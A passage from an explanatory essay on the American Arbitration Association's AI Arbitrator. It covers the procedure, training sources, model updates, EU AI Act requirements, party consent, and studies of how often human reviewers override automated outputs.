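| Claimant's submission | the claimant sends arguments, evidence and legal authority | 10 business days |
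| Respondent's submission | the respondent does the same | 10 business days |
| Reply | the claimant answers | 10 business days |
| Feedback | both parties check the software's summaries of their case | the rules give no number |
| Award | the software drafts, and the human arbitrator reviews and signs | 5 business days after the feedback deadline |

The written stages take up to eight weeks, or longer if a party asks for extra time. If the respondent declines, the claimant gets the fee back, and the case goes to ordinary arbitration if the contract provides for it.

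The software also picks the human arbitrator from the association's list. A party can object on grounds such as bias, and the software then picks someone else.

The human arbitrator starts work before the software drafts the award. According to the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026), the arbitrator reads the summaries and the parties' comments and confirms the structure of the legal analysis. The American Arbitration Association says the arbitrator can also comment on the software's analysis of each key issue before it drafts the award. In principle, the arbitrator therefore has several chances to change the result.

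The parties see the summaries but never the analysis of the issues or the draft award. A claimant can correct a summary that leaves out her invoice. But if the analysis gets her contract wrong, she finds out only when the mistake appears in the signed award. By then, the rules let the arbitrator correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors.

### What the association built it from

The National Law Review reports that the American Arbitration Association trained the system on more than 1,500 past construction awards, and experienced arbitrators and construction lawyers helped refine it. The association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* also mentions examples labelled by experts. According to Briefly's *All rise for JudgeGPT*, a digest of a magazine article, the underlying models come from OpenAI.

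The American Arbitration Association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution*, an interview with its chief information officer, Diana Didia, describes two further parts: detailed prompts that staff write, and retrieval, in which the system searches a defined collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. The specification therefore comes from several groups, and a change to what any of them supplies can change who wins. OpenAI supplies the model, the association supplies the prompts and the collection, and the parties supply the file.

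"Trained" may mean that the association used the awards to adjust a model's parameters, or that it used them to write and test its prompts. An outside expert could read a prompt and object to a sentence in it, but nobody can read parameters that way.

In either case, answers are judged against past awards. An association official told Mayer Brown that the system is "designed to replicate a human judgment". This is the stand-in score that would have counted against Mrs Donoghue. It causes less trouble here because most disputes over unpaid invoices need no new doctrine. It is less clear how well construction awards prepare a system for the other commercial cases it now takes.

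The American Arbitration Association advertises cost savings of 35% to 45% and decisions 20% to 25% sooner. Its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave nearly the same figures in October 2025, before the launch, and attributed them to early testing, so they are weak evidence about live cases. The current page doesn't give the number of cases or how often arbitrators change the drafts, although Travers Smith had remarked that parties would be interested to know whether human reviewers confirmed or overturned the results.

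### Courts that use drafting tools

Some courts also use software that helps to write judgments. The local court in Frankfurt worked with IBM on Frauke, a tool for passengers' claims against airlines over delayed flights. The court receives thousands of these claims a year, and many differ in little more than the flight, the length of the delay and the reason the airline gives. Frauke extracts these details from the file and suggests passages from earlier judgments, but the judge decides who wins. In 2023 Taiwan's Judicial Yuan, which runs the courts there, announced a language model that would draft judgments in routine criminal cases, such as drunk driving, for a judge to edit. A language model writes new sentences instead of choosing approved ones, so the judge has to check each one against the file. The AI Arbitrator leaves less to the human than Frauke does, because it proposes the outcome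 as well as the wording. Didia distinguishes the AI Arbitrator in the same way from tools that only summarise documents.

### Fixed, updated or learning in use

Anyone who runs an AI arbitrator has to choose whether to keep a fixed model, replace it at announced intervals, or use an adaptive model that learns from each new case.

| | Fixed model | Announced updates | Adaptive model |
|---|---|---|---|
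| Like cases | every case gets the same version | cases on either side of an update get different versions | any two cases may get different versions |
| Appeal and audit | a reviewer can run the case again | a reviewer can do so if the operator keeps old versions | a reviewer needs a copy of the system from that day |
| Errors | continue until someone replaces the model | continue until the next release | may shrink or spread |
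| New law | gets in only through the prompt or retrieved documents | can come with a release | gets in as rulings arrive, if the system gives them enough weight |

The AI Arbitrator mostly follows the middle column. Release 1.6, announced on 9 July 2026, fixed a fault that had let arbitrators move on to the amount of the award before giving the required feedback on the key issues, and another that had let the software use its analysis of an issue before that analysis was complete. The association also listed faults that remained, including a page that might wrongly show that the claimant had submitted no position statement, and asked users who noticed this to get in touch. Nobody trained the system to make these errors, but they could affect a result as much as a bad rule could.

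Under the American Arbitration Association's rules, the version of the rules in force at filing governs the case, but no similar provision fixes the version of the software. A roofer who filed in June could therefore keep the February rules and still receive a draft from the software's July release. Didia says that operators must validate a system again after every upgrade to the underlying model, and that many organisations cannot tell which models their tools run on.

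A fixed model avoids this problem, but it treats people equally only by repeating the same mistakes, as the scores based on outdated bail data did. It also gives frequent users time to learn how it tends to decide. The American Arbitration Association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* describes a companion product, the Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a non-binding simulated decision. A large contractor could try ten versions of an argument on the simulator and file the one that did best. This might be worth paying for, since Suttle found that the better advocate often wins when a language model is the judge.

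Retrieval makes it harder to separate fixed systems from updated ones, because if the operator adds last week's judgments to the collection, the output can change even though the model's parameters have not. In The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026), Daniel Ho of Stanford said it is "unclear and undocumented" how systems handle precedent that keeps changing. Under the AI Arbitrator's rules, the software and the human may consider only the positions, arguments and evidence in the parties' submissions. Read literally, this means that a new precedent counts only if a party cites it, and a claimant without a lawyer may not know it exists.

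An adaptive model could pick up new law and correct its own errors sooner, but only if it learns from reliable answers. Suppose it drafts 1,000 awards on one kind of clause and gets 100 wrong. The human arbitrators correct 20 of these and sign the other 80 unchanged. If the system then learns from the signed awards, it receives 20 examples that correct its mistake and 80 that confirm it. It also learns most from the parties who appear most often, so a builder with 300 cases a year, all argued by the same lawyers, will influence it far more than a roofer who appears once.

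The association has taken a small step in this direction by using feedback to improve the system's AI assistant. Since release 1.6, users have been able to rate the assistant's answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This doesn't necessarily make the model adaptive, because staff can collect the ratings and decide what to change in the next release.

### The same claim before and after an update

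Ana and Ben, two invented roofers, do identical extra work for the same builder under identical contracts. The contract requires a written order for extra work, but in both cases the site manager approved it by telephone. Each claims $18,000. On 8 July the system drafts an award rejecting Ana's claim because she has no written order. The operator installs an update on 9 July, and the next day the system drafts an award in Ben's favor because the manager's call waived the need for a written order.

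Whether Ana has been wronged depends on why the results differ:

| Cause | Ana's result | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| A court changed the law on 9 July | correct when the arbitrator signed it | usually leave it alone, as with a human judge's decision |
| The old version misread such clauses | wrong | tell Ana and let her reopen the case |
| A supplier replaced the model, and the new one reads the clause differently | open to argument | have a human decide the point for both |
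| Chance | open to argument | run both claims many times |

Chance belongs in the table because most language models have some randomness in their answers. Suppose the old version finds for the roofer in 10% of runs and the new one in 70%. With one run each, Ana and Ben get different results 66% of the time (0.1 × 0.3 when only Ana wins, plus 0.9 × 0.7 when only Ben does). Without any update, they would still get different results 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). So even if the model stays the same, its random choices must also be fixed to ensure that Ana and Ben are treated alike. The operator can fix them, but a single repeatable answer also hides how close the case was.

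With a fixed model and no randomness, Ben would have lost too. He would have been treated the same as Ana, but if the old version misread the clause, both results would have been unjust. With an adaptive model, his result might have depended on the awards that human arbitrators happened to sign on 9 July, and the change would not have appeared in any release note.

Before installing an update, operators can find such differences by running finished cases through the new version. If 30 out of 1,000 come out differently, a lawyer can read those 30 and look for the cause. Comparing overall accuracy might miss all 30, because two equally accurate versions can disagree about individual cases, as the recidivism models did.

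Ana would probably never learn about Ben, because the association keeps awards confidential. Even if she did, she could not do much, because American courts set aside awards on narrow grounds, such as fraud, bias or an arbitrator exceeding the powers the parties gave, and generally not for misapplying the law. The parties also agree not to call the arbitrator as a witness, so Ana could not ask how much of the draft the arbitrator had changed.

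### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, deals with systems like this more directly than any American statute. It defines an AI system as one that operates with some autonomy, infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". An introductory recital explains that adaptiveness means being able to learn, and so change, while in use. Because of the word "may", the definition also includes fixed models.

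The Act counts a system as high-risk if its provider intends it to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. It treats similar use in alternative dispute resolution, including arbitration, the same way, though a recital limits this to proceedings that have legal effects for the parties. A tool that drafts binding awards in Europe would clearly be high-risk, but software that only anonymises judgments or assigns cases to courtrooms would not. The recital adds that the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity".

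For high-risk systems the Act requires, among other things:

- human oversight, by people who understand the system's limits, know about the tendency to rely too much on a machine, and can disregard or reverse its output;
- protection against feedback loops in systems that go on learning, so that biased outputs do not become the material for later ones;
- logs of the system's operation, which an auditor could use to reconstruct a case;
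- a new conformity assessment, meaning a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification.

The Act also gives people a right to a clear explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision with legal effects for them. Ana could use that right if her case were European, but an explanation would not reopen her award.

A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan in its first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning, the Act does not count changes to the system and its performance as substantial when the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

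A provider can describe in advance how the system will learn, but it cannot list what the system will learn. Suppose its documentation says that it will retrain the system every month on the signed awards, and release the new version only if it agrees with a panel of experts in at least 95% of 500 test cases. The version that decided Ben's claim might satisfy this plan. The plan would then cover its new reading of the clause on written orders, even though nobody planned that reading. In Turing's terms, the plan is a complete rule and the new reading is a modest one.

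Two versions can both pass the 95% test and still disagree with each other in as many as 50 of the 500 cases, because each may disagree with the experts in a different 25. A stricter plan could also cap the number of old results that may change, and list points of law that must stay as they are until a lawyer approves a change. A provider that had thought of written orders could have put them on that list, but it could not have listed a question that nobody had yet asked, for the same reason that Hart's legislators could not say in advance whether an electric toy car was a vehicle.

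American regulators already use lists of this kind for medical software. The Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the intended changes, how the company will test them and what risks they carry. The agency reviews the plan before the product changes. By contrast, the European Act generally lets providers of AI systems for the administration of justice carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so the company that writes the list of permitted changes also judges whether the list is good enough.

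These duties were to begin in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reported in July that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as justice, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act also gives some private operators a reason not to improve their systems, because the duties generally apply to a system already on the market when they begin only if its design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities have a separate deadline.

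### What the parties agree to

Arbitration depends on consent, so a system that would be unacceptable in a criminal court may be legitimate in a dispute between two companies that chose it. Under the American Arbitration Association's rules, the parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI Arbitrator, which a human then reviews and finalises. On its page for users, the association says the tool "does not make case decisions on its own". Both descriptions can be true because a preliminary decision is not an award, but a party who has read only the web page might not realise that the software proposes who should win.

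Consent can also come long before the dispute. Hinckley Allen discusses contract clauses that commit certain claims to the AI Arbitrator, and provisions that would bind subcontractors to the same arrangement. A roofer who signs such a contract in 2026 and has a dispute with the builder in 2029 has agreed to software that did not exist when she signed. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Rules, Forms, and Fees* states that the rules may also change as technology advances. Under the February rules, a respondent can still refuse the process when a claim arrives, which is a better safeguard than consent given three years earlier.

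In a 2023 speech to the Law Society of Scotland, Vos named two conditions for machine-made decisions: the parties must know which decisions a machine made, and they must always be able to appeal to a human judge. Users of the AI Arbitrator know that software writes a draft, but not how much of it remains in their award. A human checks the draft before the decision, but no human reviews the decision afterwards. This check protects the parties less than an appeal would, because they cannot point out errors in a draft they have not seen.

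Some lawmakers and courts restrict delegation to AI rather than leaving it entirely to the parties. Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 an arbitrator in California may not delegate "any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI. In *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, the Quebec Superior Court annulled an award because the arbitrator had improperly delegated decision-making to AI.

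Whether the AI Arbitrator would break the Californian rule depends on what counts as part of the process. An arbitrator who reads the whole file and reaches a view before borrowing the draft's wording has delegated very little, while one who signs the draft because it seems sensible has delegated nearly everything. The two awards could be identical. Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) reports that the association's general guidance from 2025 requires arbitrators to check AI output against primary sources and keep full control of the decision, but an outsider cannot tell from a signature whether an arbitrator has done so.

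### How often reviewers change a machine's answer

The association relies on human review to catch errors and to make the award a human decision. Evidence from other fields suggests that reviewers often leave a machine's answer unchanged. From 2014, job centres in Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reported that they did so in about 0.6% of cases, partly because they lacked time and feared questions from supervisors. The judges in Dane County departed from the PSA's recommendation far more often, in about 30% of cases. However, a risk score leaves the judge to work out the decision, while a draft award already contains a decision and the reasons for it.

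Reviewers may change few drafts because they are careless or because the drafts are good. To tell which, researchers need cases in which they know the machine is wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) reports a test in which 27 radiologists rated X-rays after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. Arbitrators decide legal questions and have days rather than minutes, but the study shows that even experts who can see the original evidence may follow a bad suggestion.

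Reviewers do better in some settings. A county in Pennsylvania gave staff on its child-abuse hotline a risk score for each call, and a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although they did not know about the fault. They had talked to the callers and could look up the families' records, so they had information from outside the software that could give them reason to doubt a score.

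An arbitrator who reads the parties' documents has such grounds too. But the software has already summarised the documents, listed the issues and analysed them, and the arbitrator may consider nothing outside the submissions. The arbitrator also has little time. The award is due five business days after the feedback deadline, and the $2,500 has to pay both the association and the arbitrator. If the association kept $1,000 and the arbitrator charged $500 an hour, the arbitrator would have three hours for the whole case. Studying every exhibit from the beginning would use up much of the saving the association advertises.

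Arbitrators may also become worse at spotting errors if they mostly edit AI drafts. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun to use AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When the same doctors worked without it, they found a growth in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before the AI was introduced. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall.

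The association could measure how much the draft influences its own reviewers with little extra work. In, say, one case in ten, it could ask the arbitrator to record a provisional result before opening the draft. If arbitrators who decide first disagree with the software in 15% of cases, while those who start from the draft change the result in 2%, most of the disagreement disappears once people see the draft. This would also keep arbitrators in practice at deciding cases themselves.
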